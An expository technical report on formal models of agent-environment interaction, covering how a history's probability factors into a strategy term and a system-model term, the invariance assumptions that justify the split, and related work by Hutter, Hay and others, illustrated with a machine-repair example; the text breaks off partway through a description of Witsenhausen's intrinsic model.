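# Formal models of how an agent interacts with its environment: separating the system model from the decision rule

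## Background: agents, environments and what passes between them

In control theory, game theory and artificial intelligence, an *agent* is anything that repeatedly chooses an action and observes the result. Examples include a thermostat, a card player, and a doctor who treats a patient over several visits. Everything else is the agent's *environment*, as *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (Sutton, 2022) defines it. A formal model has to specify how likely each response of the environment is and how the agent chooses. Researchers usually specify these separately, describing the environment once and then trying different ways of choosing. This separation is legitimate only under certain conditions, which the notation tends to hide.

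### Actions, observations and the history

Time runs in discrete steps. At step $t$ the agent sends an *action* $a_t$ to the environment and then receives an *observation* $o_t$ back. The *history* after $t$ steps is the sequence

$$h_t = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots a_t o_t,$$

and $h_0$ is the empty history, before anything has happened. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, build their definitions on little more than this: a countable set of at least two actions and a countable set of at least one observation. An agent with a single action would have nothing to choose, whereas an agent that always receives the same observation can still act, if blindly.

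In this convention the agent moves first. Some authors start with an observation instead. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the environments in which developers train and test language-model agents, does this. Its actions are mostly pieces of text. The choice doesn't matter, because we can turn a model that starts with an observation into one that starts with an action by adding an opening step in which every action just produces the first observation.

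Just before the agent chooses $a_{t+1}$, $h_t$ has already happened, and an agent with a good memory knows it. What follows, $a_{t+1}$, $o_{t+1}$, $a_{t+2}$ and so on, is still uncertain. With each step, one more action and one more observation become known. The past and the future both depend on conditions that the agent cannot see directly. *How to Disentangle the Past and the Future*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes these conditions as lying "behind walls and hills and inside skulls". Because of this shared dependence, learning about the past reduces uncertainty about what comes next.

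### System model, decision rule and strategy

Conditional probabilities describe what may happen in the future given a known past. $P(A \mid B)$ is the probability of $A$ among the cases where $B$ holds, which equals $P(A \text{ and } B)/P(B)$.

The *system model* is the collection of probabilities

$$p(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)$$

of each next observation, given the history and the latest action. It may depend on the whole history. Many textbooks treat only the Markov decision process, a special case in which the agent observes the full state of the environment, and the current state and latest action are all that matters for what comes next.

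A *decision rule* maps what the agent knows at a single step to an action, or to probabilities over actions. For an agent that knows the whole history, the rule is $d_t(a_t \mid h_{t-1})$. A *strategy* is the collection of decision rules for all steps, $\pi = (d_1, d_2, \dots)$. Wu's MIT lecture slides, *MDPs and (PO)MDPs* (2022), also distinguish the rule for one step from the sequence of rules, though many other authors use *policy* for either. Abel and colleagues define an agent as a function from histories to probabilities over actions, and so see no real distinction between an agent and a policy.

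The system model takes a history and an action and returns probabilities for the next observation. The decision rule takes a history and returns probabilities for the next action. Applying them in turn gives every possible history a probability, which is the product of a factor for the environment and a factor for the agent. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, states that the environment's dynamics and the policy together "induce a joint distribution over the history".

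### The repair example

A workshop has a machine that is faulty with probability 0.3 and otherwise sound. At step one, the operator either tests it, at a cost of 0.5, or skips the test. A test shows a red light with probability 0.9 if the machine is faulty and 0.2 if it is sound; otherwise it shows green. If the operator skips the test, the display stays blank. At step two, the operator either runs the machine unrepaired or repairs it first, at a cost of 4. A repaired machine always works, and an unrepaired one works only if it is sound. A working machine is worth 10 and a broken one is worth 0. The operator's last observation is whether the machine works.

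The operator is the agent, and the machine and the test equipment are the environment. Whether the machine is faulty or sound is its *hidden state*, which the operator sees only through observations. The description above refers to the hidden state, but the system model is defined without it, so we have to eliminate it by calculation. A test shows red on a faulty machine in 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 of all cases and on a sound one in 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, for a total of 0.41. The probability that an unrepaired machine works after a red light is the share of sound machines among those that show red, 0.14/0.41, or about 0.34. After a green light, it is 0.56/0.59, or about 0.95.

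| History so far | Action | Next observation |
|---|---|---|
| none | test | red 0.41, green 0.59 |
| none | skip | blank 1 |
| test, red | run | works 0.34, fails 0.66 |
| test, green | run | works 0.95, fails 0.05 |
| skip, blank | run | works 0.70, fails 0.30 |
| any of the last three | repair | works 1 |

The payoff depends only on actions and observations. An operator who tests, gets a red result, repairs and ends up with a working machine receives 10 − 0.5 − 4 = 5.5. In the best possible history, the operator skips the test, runs the machine and finds that it works, for a payoff of 10. In the worst, the operator tests, runs the machine anyway and sees it fail, for a payoff of −0.5.

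One strategy is to test, then repair on red and run on green or blank. An operator who always tests never sees a blank, but the decision rule for step two must still include an instruction for one, so that it covers every possible observation. The system model is complete in the same way. It includes what a test would show even if the operator never tests, so a single table can be used to judge many strategies. For an operator who skips the test, running is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average and repairing is worth 10 − 4 = 6. An operator who is considering a test can use the table's other lines without studying the machine again.

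### Describing the environment once

That convenience depends on assuming *invariance*, which means that the system model stays the same when the strategy changes. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) includes this assumption in the definition of the problem, where the transition probability is "completely determined by the environment and is not affected by any policy".

In the repair example, invariance holds if, as one would expect, a workshop's plan to test a machine has no effect on whether the machine is faulty. It would fail if the supplier could read each workshop's maintenance plan and sent its worst machines to the workshops that never test. The figure of 0.3 would then hold for one strategy but not for another, and a workshop that used the old table to work out a better strategy would be wrong about what it gains.

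A different problem arises if the supplier is honest but the mechanic tests only the machines that rattle. These are faulty more often than the rest, so more than 41 per cent of the tests in the workshop's records will show red. The machines have not changed, and a test on a randomly chosen one would still show red with probability 0.41. The recorded frequency depends on both the machines' behaviour and the mechanic's choice of which ones to test, so a system model that uses it describes both instead of the machines alone.

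When can one describe the environment once and then vary the decision rule freely? Part of the answer follows mathematically from the definitions alone. The rest is empirical, because invariance is a claim about how a particular agent and environment interact, and that claim can be false.

### Where the model comes from

Game theorists drew the interaction as a tree. In papers of 1950 and 1953, Harold Kuhn gave games the form that is still standard, in which each branching point belongs to a player or to chance. The points that a player cannot tell apart form an *information set*, which MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) illustrates with a tiny version of poker that Kuhn devised. In Etessami's lecture notes (2016), a player's pure strategy is then a function that assigns an action to every position where the player moves. Dynamic programming dealt with a single decision maker facing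 chance, as in deciding when to replace factory machinery, one of the examples in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954). Bellman first defined a policy as a sequence of decisions, then pointed out that it is enough to have a rule that picks each decision from the current state of the system. Control engineers had worked on optimal control since the 1800s, though according to a short history, *The communities of sequential decision problems*, they concentrated on systems without chance. Stochastic control added random disturbances and noisy measurements, so the controller has to act on its record of measurements instead of the true state. The "separation principle" that Wu proves for linear systems with quadratic costs lets an engineer design the estimation of the state and the response to the estimate separately. This separation is between two parts of the controller, not between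 the controller and the system.

Marcus Hutter's theory of universal agents, developed from 2000 on, dropped the assumption that the designer knows the environment. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, assigns a probability to every computable environment and takes the actions with the highest expected reward under that mixture. It interacts with its environment in the usual cycle, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes by making each action a function of everything that came before, and each observation and reward a function of that same history plus the latest action. Hay (2005), in *Optimal Agents*, a talk that credits Hutter's book, replaced reward with any effect in the world that someone might care about, such as the temperature of a room. Hay defined an agent as a system isolated from its environment apart from an input/output channel, and argued that the formula for its expected utility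 follows from that isolation together with a fixed function from inputs to outputs. The formula already contains an invariance that results from isolation, since the probability of the environment's reaction depends on the past inputs and outputs but not on which agent produced those outputs. In 2012, a LessWrong contributor writing as royf covered similar ground in a series of posts and also modelled the agent's internal workings. *The Bayesian Agent* (2012) splits the agent into an "inference policy", by which each new input changes its internal state, and an "action policy", which selects an action in each internal state. An earlier post in the series illustrates which parts of a system can be chosen, using the example of a rover on its way to Mars whose engineers can still rewrite its software but cannot alter its sensors or the physics of the planet.

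### The same things under other names

Sutton argues that psychology, economics, control theory, neuroscience and artificial intelligence share one model of the decision maker and differ mainly in what they call its parts. In psychology, an organism receives stimuli and sends responses. In control theory, a controller receives the state and sends control signals to a plant. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a short dictionary for translating between the terms of control theory and those of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents learning from reward. The dictionary extends easily to game theory and universal agents.

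| Term | Reinforcement learning | Control theory | Game theory | Universal agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent | agent | controller, decision maker | player | agent |
| environment | environment, world | system, plant | chance and the other players | environment |
| action | action | control | move, action | action, output |
| observation | observation; state, if fully visible | measurement | what tells one information set from another | percept (observation with reward), input |
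| history | history, trajectory | record of measurements and controls | path through the tree | history |
| system model | dynamics, transition probabilities | transition function with random noise | the tree with its chance probabilities | environment |
| decision rule | decision rule, policy | control law at one time | choice at an information set | policy at one history |
| strategy | policy | policy, feedback controller | strategy | policy, agent function |
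| payoff | reward | cost, with the sign reversed | payoff | reward, utility |

Reward and cost differ only in sign. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) writes the expected cost of a policy as minus its value, so minimising one maximises the other. The letters are more likely to confuse readers, because the same letter can stand for different things. In control theory $x$ is the state of the system, but Powell, in *Notational conflicts in the RL literature*, prefers it for the decision, as in mathematical programming, and Hay uses it for the agent's input. Wu, writing about control, uses $y$ for a noisy measurement, which is an observation, while Hay uses it for the agent's output, which is an action.

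*Environment* has two meanings. In ordinary use it is the thing the agent deals with, but for Abel and colleagues, and in the theory of universal agents, it is the system model, the function that gives the probabilities of the next observation. The distinction becomes important when there are several agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives each agent a "personal environment", a system model for what that agent alone receives, which includes the behaviour of all the other agents. A game theorist would list those agents' strategies separately. Including them in one player's system model makes invariance a much stronger demand, because the other players must then respond to the same history as they did before, even when this player adopts a new strategy.

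## How the probability of a history splits into two factors

The probability of a history splits into a factor for the agent and a factor for the environment. This follows in a few lines from the definition of conditional probability and holds however entangled the agent and the environment are, so treating them separately needs a different justification.

### The product formula

By definition, $P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$. A history of $t$ steps consists of the history before it, one more action and one more observation. Applying the definition twice gives

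$$P(h_t) = P(h_{t-1})\;P(a_t \mid h_{t-1})\;P(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t).$$

The same step works for $h_{t-1}$, then for $h_{t-2}$, and so on down to the empty history, which has probability 1. The result is the *chain rule* for histories:

$$P(a_1 o_1 \dots a_t o_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} P(a_k \mid h_{k-1})\,P(o_k \mid h_{k-1}, a_k).$$

Now we substitute. The probability of the next action comes from the decision rule $d_k$, and the probability of the next observation comes from the system model $p$. With the terms of each kind collected together,

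$$P^{\pi}(h_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} d_k(a_k \mid h_{k-1}) \;\times\; \prod_{k=1}^{t} p(o_k \mid h_{k-1}, a_k).$$

The superscript $\pi$ denotes the agent's strategy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines the history distribution as this product.

Suppose the operator tests the machine, then repairs it if the light is red and runs it if the light is green. The history "test, green, run, works" then has probability 1 × 0.59 × 1 × (0.56/0.59) = 0.56. The two ones come from the strategy, which prescribes both actions with certainty. The table below gives the same calculation for every history that the machine and the test equipment allow.

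| History | System model's factor | Strategy's factor | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| test, red, run, works | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| test, red, run, fails | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| test, red, repair, works | 0.41 | 1 | 0.41 |
| test, green, run, works | 0.56 | 1 | 0.56 |
| test, green, run, fails | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |
| test, green, repair, works | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| skip, blank, run, works | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| skip, blank, run, fails | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
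| skip, blank, repair, works | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 1, as it should. If the strategy changes, only its factor needs recalculating. Suppose the operator tosses a coin to decide whether to test, and always runs an untested machine. The three positive entries then halve to 0.205, 0.28 and 0.015. The probability of running an untested machine that works rises from 0 to 0.35, and the probability of running one that fails rises from 0 to 0.15.

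### Later actions and the double bar

The system model's factor is written $p(o_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$, where $o_{1:t}$ is short for $o_1 \dots o_t$. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, read it as the probability that the environment produces these observations when the agent takes these actions. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls the same quantity the probability of a history given the environment and the actions alone.

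An observation must not depend on actions that come after it. This is the *non-anticipation* condition, which Hutter calls the chronological condition. It requires that two action sequences which agree up to step $t$ give the same probabilities to the observations up to step $t$. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, write it as an equation that has to hold for every final action $a_t$:

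$$p(o_{1:t-1} \,\|\, a_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{o_t} p(o_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

In the repair example, a red light has probability 0.14 + 0.27 = 0.41 when the actions are test and run, and 0.41 when they are test and repair. If these probabilities differed, the light would depend on a decision the operator had not yet made. One-step probabilities satisfy the condition automatically, because each depends only on what has already happened. The condition matters when someone specifies the probabilities of whole observation sequences directly, because those probabilities could violate it.

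The agent is under the same restriction. In the textbook section *2.1 Agents and Environments*, an agent's commands can depend only on the inputs it has received so far, not on its full record of inputs, which includes future ones.

A later action can be evidence about an earlier observation, even though it cannot affect it. An operator who follows "test, repair if red, run if green" and is now running the machine must have seen a green light. So $P^{\pi}(\text{red} \mid \text{test, run}) = 0$, while $p(\text{red} \,\|\, \text{test, run}) = 0.41$. With the single bar, we keep only those histories produced by the strategy in which the operator tested and ran. With the double bar, we fix the actions at "test, run" whatever the light shows. The probability that the machine works is 0.56/0.59, or 0.95, with the single bar and 0.14 + 0.56 = 0.70 with the double bar. The second figure is the share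 of sound machines, since an operator who runs the machine regardless gets no benefit from the test.

Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, explains $f(x \,\|\, y)$ as a function in which $y$ is a supplied parameter. The function $f$ has no underlying joint distribution, whereas a conditional probability $g(x \mid y)$ comes from a joint distribution $g(xy)$. Hutter calls functions like $f$ *chronological conditional semimeasures*, which obscures this difference. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, kept the name but warned that such functions do not specify conditional probabilities, and a year later Leike replaced "conditional" with "contextual". Veness and colleagues write the same functions with a single bar, so readers have to check each time which kind of probability an author means.

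A system model gives a separate probability distribution over observations for each action sequence, not a joint distribution over actions and observations. The second column of the table adds up to 4 because there are four possible action sequences, and the observation probabilities add up to 1 for each. The system model does not determine how likely the operator is to test, but supplying probabilities for the actions always turns it into a joint distribution. If both actions have probability 1/2 at both steps, each entry is divided by 4 and the column adds up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter use these uniform action probabilities in a proof and note that any others would work as well.

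A *semimeasure* allows for an interaction that stops. If the environment is a computer program, it may run forever without producing its next output, and then the probabilities of the possible observations add up to less than 1. For example, if the test equipment freezes for good in one test out of a hundred, red and green have a total probability of 0.99, and the remaining 0.01 belongs to no observation. A *chronological semimeasure* satisfies the equation of Veness and colleagues with "at least" in place of "equals". An ordinary semimeasure over histories must also satisfy a similar inequality at the actions. A system model violates it at the first action, because the empty history has the value 1, while "test" and "skip" have 1 each, for a total of 2. Wyeth and Hutter show that a function is a chronological semimeasure exactly when it is the product of the observation terms of some ordinary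 semimeasure. They add that this equivalence does not seem to hold if a computer program must be able to approximate both functions from below, as the theory of universal agents usually requires.

### Infinite histories

An agent that never stops produces an infinite history, and a single infinite history usually has probability 0. If the workshop tests a different machine every day, the probability that the light is green on each of the first ten days is $0.59^{10}$, or about 0.005, and the probability that it is green every day forever is 0. Every other infinite sequence of lights also has probability 0, although one of them must occur.

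Probabilities therefore have to be assigned to sets of infinite histories. A *cylinder set* contains all the infinite histories that begin with a given finite one, and the product formula gives its probability. Majeed builds the other events from cylinder sets. For instance, "the light is eventually red" is the union of the cylinder sets for a first red light on day one, on day two, and so on.

To define a probability measure on infinite sequences, the formula must give each cylinder set a probability equal to the total for its one-step continuations. It does if the decision rule's probabilities add up to 1 over the actions and the system model's add up to 1 over the observations. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem of 1949 then guarantees that exactly one probability measure on infinite sequences agrees with the formula on every cylinder set. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) applies the theorem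 to a Markov process under a fixed policy. It also covers continuous observations, with integrals in place of sums. Semimeasures need an adjustment because some probability is lost when an interaction stops. Leike assigns the lost probability to the finite histories at which the interaction stops, and so works with both finite and infinite sequences.

### The chain rule splits any joint distribution

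The derivation of the chain rule does not depend on the $a$'s being actions or the $o$'s being observations. One could label the letters of a novel alternately as actions and observations, and the formula would hold exactly for any probability distribution over novels. It would also hold with the order of time reversed. Splitting a history's probability into two factors is therefore no evidence that the history came from an agent interacting with an environment.

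For an agent that follows strategy $\pi$, the second factor in the chain rule is a product of terms $P^{\pi}(o_k \mid h_{k-1}, a_k)$. When we replace each term with $p(o_k \mid h_{k-1}, a_k)$, which does not depend on $\pi$, we assume that the term is the same for every strategy under which that history and action can occur. This assumption is called invariance. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) gives every action and observation a superscript for the policy that generated it, but uses a single function $\rho$, without a superscript, for the probabilities of the observations.

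Suppose the supplier who reads maintenance plans sends machines that are faulty with probability 0.6 to workshops that never test, and machines that are faulty with probability 0.3 to all the others. One workshop never tests, another tosses a coin to decide whether to test, and both run their untested machines. The history "skip, blank, run, works" has probability 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 in the first workshop and 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.35 in the second. The chain rule holds in both, but an untested machine works with probability 0.4 in the first and 0.7 in the second, so no single table gives the right probabilities for both workshops.

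Neither workshop could discover this from its own records, however long it kept them. Invariance concerns how the joint distributions for different strategies compare, so a single joint distribution can neither confirm nor refute it.

### Premises that justify invariance

Three premises are together enough to make invariance true.

1. *Isolation*: the agent and the environment affect each other only through the actions and observations.
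2. *Fixed function*: a single function determines how the agent responds to every history, and nothing that happens in the environment alters this function.
3. *Independent randomness*: whatever is random in the agent's choices is statistically independent of whatever is random in the environment.

Leike calls isolation the "dualistic model" and considers it accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, but often false for agents in the real world. Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI's policy as "fixed and not overwritten by anything that happens in the environment" and mention the common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't part of the game. An agent with a fixed policy can still learn, for example by behaving differently after a bad experience, provided that the policy takes the whole history as its input.

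To derive the result from the premises, we collect everything random in the environment into one variable, $w$, and everything random in the agent into another, $u$. In the repair example, $w$ is the machine's condition together with the light a test would show. Its four possible values, with their probabilities, are faulty and red (0.27), faulty and green (0.03), sound and red (0.14), and sound and green (0.56). For the operator who tosses a coin, $u$ is how the coin lands.

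Because of isolation and the fixed function, each action depends only on the history and $u$, and each observation depends only on the history, the latest action and $w$. A history $h_t$ therefore occurs exactly when two things are true. The value of $u$ has to be one for which the agent responds to each part of the history with the action listed next. The value of $w$ has to be one for which the environment responds to those same actions with the observations listed. Call these two sets of values $U_{\pi}(h_t)$ and $W(h_t)$. Since $u$ and $w$ are independent,

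$$P^{\pi}(h_t) = P(u \in U_{\pi}(h_t)) \times P(w \in W(h_t)).$$

The strategy appears only in the first factor. The second is $p(o_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$, and by isolation the distribution of $w$ does not depend on the strategy either. For the history "test, green, run, works", $W$ contains one value, a sound machine that would show green, with probability 0.56. For "test, red, repair, works", it contains both values with a red light, whose probabilities add up to 0.41. These are the entries in the table, calculated here without the one-step probabilities.

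The supplier who reads maintenance plans violates isolation, because the distribution of $w$ then depends on the strategy. Violating either of the other premises also yields a wrong table. Suppose an engineer who can see inside the machine changes the operator's instructions from "run" to "repair" whenever a faulty machine has shown green. The operator then runs only sound machines after a green light, so in the workshop's records these machines always work. The correct probability is 0.95, and a new operator whose instructions the engineer left alone would see some machines fail after a green light.

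To see why independent randomness matters, suppose the operator has no coin and instead tests the machines with odd serial numbers. These are half of all machines, but they come from a night shift and are faulty with probability 0.5, while the even-numbered ones are faulty with probability 0.1, so the average is still 0.3. A test in this workshop shows red with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, compared with 0.41 if a real coin decided which machines to test. An untested machine works with probability 0.9, compared with 0.7 under a real coin. An operator who used this workshop's records to judge a policy of running every machine untested would expect a payoff of 9 per machine but get 7.

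The premises overlap somewhat. The engineer reaches the operator from outside the channel, which also violates isolation, and one could treat the serial number as an observation that the model leaves out. The premises are also stronger than necessary. An operator's body heat warms the workshop, an influence outside the channel, but the system model stays the same if the warmth does not affect the machine or the light.

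### Hay's derivation

Hay defines an agent by its *agent function*, which maps the sequence of past inputs to the next output. The function needs no access to past outputs, because anyone who has the function and the inputs can work them out. Writing $f$ for the agent function and using this report's symbols for actions and observations, Hay's formula for the probability of a history is

$$P(h_t \mid f) = P(h_{t-1} \mid f)\;\big[a_t = f(o_{1:t-1})\big]\;p(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t),$$

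where the square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

Hay does not go through the steps that lead from isolation and a fixed function to this formula, but they are easy to fill in. The chain rule on its own gives

$$P(h_t \mid f) = P(h_{t-1} \mid f)\;P(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, f)\;P(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t, f).$$

The middle term becomes the bracket because the function is fixed: an agent that still has the function $f$ at step $t$ can only send the output that $f$ prescribes. Isolation removes $f$ from the last term. If the environment receives only outputs from the agent, its next response must have the same probabilities for any two agents that have sent the same outputs.

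Hay's agents are deterministic, so the derivation doesn't need independent randomness. We can extend it to an agent that randomises by treating the agent as a lottery over deterministic functions, where each function $f$ has probability $q(f)$. Averaging Hay's formula over the lottery gives the system model's factor multiplied by the total probability of all the functions that would have produced the listed actions. This holds only if the draw is independent of the environment. In the workshop that decides by serial number, the draw isn't independent, because the function that outputs "test" is drawn more often for faulty machines.

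Isolation has a further use in Hay's talk. If $e$ is the effect that someone cares about, its probability is

$$P(e \mid f) = \sum_{h} P(e \mid h)\,P(h \mid f),$$

where the sum runs over complete histories. The term $P(e \mid h)$ does not contain $f$, so the effect may depend on the agent only through its inputs and outputs. This would be false for an air conditioner whose own processor heats the room. Two programs that send the same signals to the compressor could leave the room at different temperatures if one of them needs more computation than the other. An exact model of the thermometer readings for each program would not repair the formula, because the error is in the step from the history to the effect.

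In the repair example, the payoff depends only on the history, so this complication does not arise. An operator who tests the machine, repairs it on red and runs it on green has an expected payoff of 0.41 × 5.5 + 0.56 × 9.5 + 0.03 × (−0.5) = 7.56, compared with 7 for running the machine without testing it.

### From a joint distribution back to an environment

Wyeth and Hutter give names to two maps, one for each direction. The map *dual* takes a system model and a strategy and combines them into a joint distribution by means of the product formula:

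$$\text{dual}(p, \pi)(h_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} d_k(a_k \mid h_{k-1})\,p(o_k \mid h_{k-1}, a_k).$$

The map *env* starts from a joint distribution $P$ over histories and keeps only the terms for the observations:

$$\text{env}(P)(o_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} P(o_k \mid h_{k-1}, a_k).$$

If $P$ came from *dual* and gives every history a positive probability, *env* returns the original system model. But *env* also produces something with the form of a system model from the novels with alternating letters. Whether its output is useful when the strategy changes depends on invariance.

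When some actions have probability zero, *env* cannot recover the whole environment. Applying *dual* to the repair table and the strategy "test, repair if red, run if green" gives a joint distribution with three possible histories, whose probabilities are 0.41, 0.56 and 0.03. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) calls the histories that can occur for a given agent and environment *realizable*. From these three histories, *env* can recover what a test shows, what happens when the operator repairs after a red light, and what happens when the operator runs the machine after a green one. It cannot recover the other five of the table's eight lines, counting a repair after each of the three possible displays as a separate line.

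Take the probability that a machine works if the operator runs it after a red light. By definition, it is

$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{test, red, run}) = \frac{P(\text{test, red, run, works})}{P(\text{test, red, run})} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

Multiplying out gives $x \times 0 = 0$, which every number $x$ satisfies. Under this strategy, an environment in which such machines always work and one in which they never work give the same joint distribution, so we cannot tell them apart from that distribution. The system model that went into *dual* contained the correct value, 0.34, but it was multiplied by zero, and the product does not retain it.

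An undefined line causes no problem when the environment itself rules out the history. A blank display after a test has probability zero whatever the operator does, so the line for running the machine after one is also undefined, but no strategy will ever need it. By contrast, an operator with a different strategy may well run a machine after a red light, and would then need the line for that case.

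An agent that gives every action a positive probability avoids this problem. Suppose the operator departs from the plan one time in a hundred at each step. The history "test, red, run, works" now has probability 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.14, and "test, red, run" has probability 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.41. When we divide the first by the second, the strategy's terms cancel, and the probability of "works" given "test, red, run" is 0.14/0.41, or 0.34. For this reason, Wyeth and Hutter require a joint distribution that is positive everywhere. The *universal distribution*, a weighted mixture of all the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below, meets this requirement.

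Independence also matters for mixtures, where it concerns someone's beliefs about the agent and the environment. Veness and colleagues note that a weighted average of environments is itself an environment, so uncertainty about the system model alone doesn't prevent the split into two factors. Wyeth and Hutter also consider uncertainty about the strategy, giving each pair of a strategy and an environment a weight and adding up the weighted joint distributions. If each weight is the product of one number for the strategy and one for the environment, the sum factorises. It equals *dual* of the average environment and the average strategy, and *env* returns the average environment.

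Suppose a workshop's machines come from one of two equally likely suppliers, and each machine is faulty with probability 0.1 if the supplier is the good one and 0.5 if it is the bad one. If the choice to test is independent of the supplier, *env* gives a probability of 0.41 for a red light after a test. If an observer instead believes that the bad supplier's customers always test and the good supplier's customers never do, *env* gives 0.55. This is the same as for the workshop that went by serial numbers, because here too the choice to test carries information about the machine. Wyeth and Hutter's "joint AIXI" plans with the *env* of the universal distribution, which has no guarantee of independent weights, so the agent's own actions can change the probability it assigns to each environment.

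## What an agent can and cannot know when it acts

An operator who has just seen a red light still does not know whether the machine is faulty. This limit comes from what the two factors of the product formula contain. The environment's factor contains the hidden state, and the agent's factor contains a memory.

### Four kernels

A *kernel* gives the probability of each value of one quantity, given the values of others. The LessWrong contributor royf, who used the Mars rover example, describes an agent and its environment with four kernels. Here $s_t$ is the hidden state and $m_t$ is the memory state after step $t$. If the agent moves first, the kernels are as follows.

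| Kernel | Formula | On the rover | Can engineers change it after the landing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| world dynamics | $\tau(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_t)$ | how Mars, and the rover's position on it, respond to the wheels and the arm | no |
| sensing | $\sigma(o_t \mid s_t)$ | what the instruments register | no |
| memory update | $q(m_t \mid m_{t-1}, o_t)$ | what the software keeps | yes |
| action choice | $d(a_t \mid m_{t-1})$ | which commands the software sends | yes |

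In royf's posts, $p$ stands for the dynamics and $\pi$ for the action choice, but this report already uses those letters for the system model and the strategy.

The last column depends on who is designing and when. Before the launch, the engineers could have fitted different instruments and so chosen $\sigma$ as well. A teacher can change what a pupil notices and remembers but not how the pupil's eyes work. Even for an agent designed from scratch, the laws of physics limit what its sensors can detect and what its motors can move.

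Multiplying the kernels gives the probability of a complete course of events, including the parts that nobody records. To get the probability of a history, we sum over all the hidden states and memory states. The agent's kernels do not contain $s$ and the environment's do not contain $m$, so the sum splits:

$$P^{\pi}(h_t) = \Big[\sum_{m} P(m_0)\prod_{k=1}^{t} d(a_k \mid m_{k-1})\,q(m_k \mid m_{k-1}, o_k)\Big] \times \Big[\sum_{s} P(s_0)\prod_{k=1}^{t} \tau(s_k \mid s_{k-1}, a_k)\,\sigma(o_k \mid s_k)\Big].$$

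The second bracket is the system model's factor, $p(o_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$. The split requires the starting memory to be independent of the starting state, which is a case of the independent randomness discussed earlier.

In the repair example, the state must record both the machine's condition and whether a test is under way, because sensing depends only on the current state. Testing a faulty machine moves the state from "faulty, idle" to "faulty, under test". In the new state, $\sigma$ gives red a probability of 0.9, whereas in the old one the display is certain to be blank. Summing over the machine's two conditions gives the 0.41 in the original table.

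### No clairvoyance and no telekinesis

Two independences follow from the form of the kernels, and royf's names for them are "no clairvoyance" and "no telekinesis". No clairvoyance means that an agent learns about the world only through its senses and its memory:

$$P(m_t \mid m_{t-1}, o_t, s_t) = q(m_t \mid m_{t-1}, o_t).$$

To derive this, take the product of all the terms up to and including the one for $m_t$. Only $q$ contains $m_t$. If we divide the product by its own sum over $m_t$, every other term cancels, and the remaining term does not contain $s_t$. The same argument applied to $s_t$ gives the other independence, that an agent influences the world only through its actions:

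$$P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_t, m_{t-1}) = \tau(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_t).$$

An operator who always tests will remember a red light for 90 per cent of the faulty machines and 20 per cent of the sound ones, so the memory carries information about the fault. But the operator remembers red for every machine that showed red, faulty or sound, so the memory depends on the fault only through the light. The rover has no instrument that responds to sweetness, so $\sigma$ is the same for sweet and unsweet soil that are otherwise alike, and no memory update can make the software reflect the difference.

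Our earlier examples include violations of both. When the engineer looks inside the machine and then changes the operator's instructions, the operator gains a kind of clairvoyance. When the supplier reads a workshop's maintenance plans, the workshop's intentions affect its machines before anyone has acted, which is telekinesis in royf's sense.

A commenter on royf's post objected that a sufficiently intelligent agent could change $\sigma$, for instance by designing and building new sensors. The post's discussion of the rover's arm suggests a reply. Lowering the arm to the ground improves the soil sample, but it does so by changing the arm's position, which is part of the state. The kernel $\sigma$ covers every possible state, including those with the arm down and those in which the rover has built itself a sweetness gauge. Building the gauge therefore changes $s_t$ but not $\sigma$.

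This reply works, but it requires a $\sigma$ that covers every sensor the agent might build, which is much larger than one that covers only its current sensors. An engineer who wrote down only the smaller $\sigma$ will have no probabilities for the new states. The reply also doesn't help with an agent that rewrites its own software, because $q$ is not part of $s_t$.

*Cartesian world models* have the same four parts, named *execute*, *observe*, *orient* and *decide*. They start from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the textbook model of an agent that acts on a hidden state and receives noisy observations, but drop the reward and add the agent's internal states. *Observe* takes both the latest action and the new state as inputs, so the workshop's state could be just "faulty" or "sound". *Decide* is not part of the model, since the model is meant to describe the situation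 in which an agent chooses *decide*. The internal states also have a wider role than royf's memory, because an agent may have preferences about them as well as about the outside world. For example, a person may value being happy.

### Witsenhausen's intrinsic model

The four kernels describe how knowledge arises. In 1971 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen took a different approach and specified directly which situations a decision maker can tell apart. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2022), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, restate this *intrinsic model* and adapt it to games. Its ingredients are:

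- *Nature*, a set $\Omega$ of everything uncertain that nobody decides;
- the decisions, each with a set $U_a$ of available actions;
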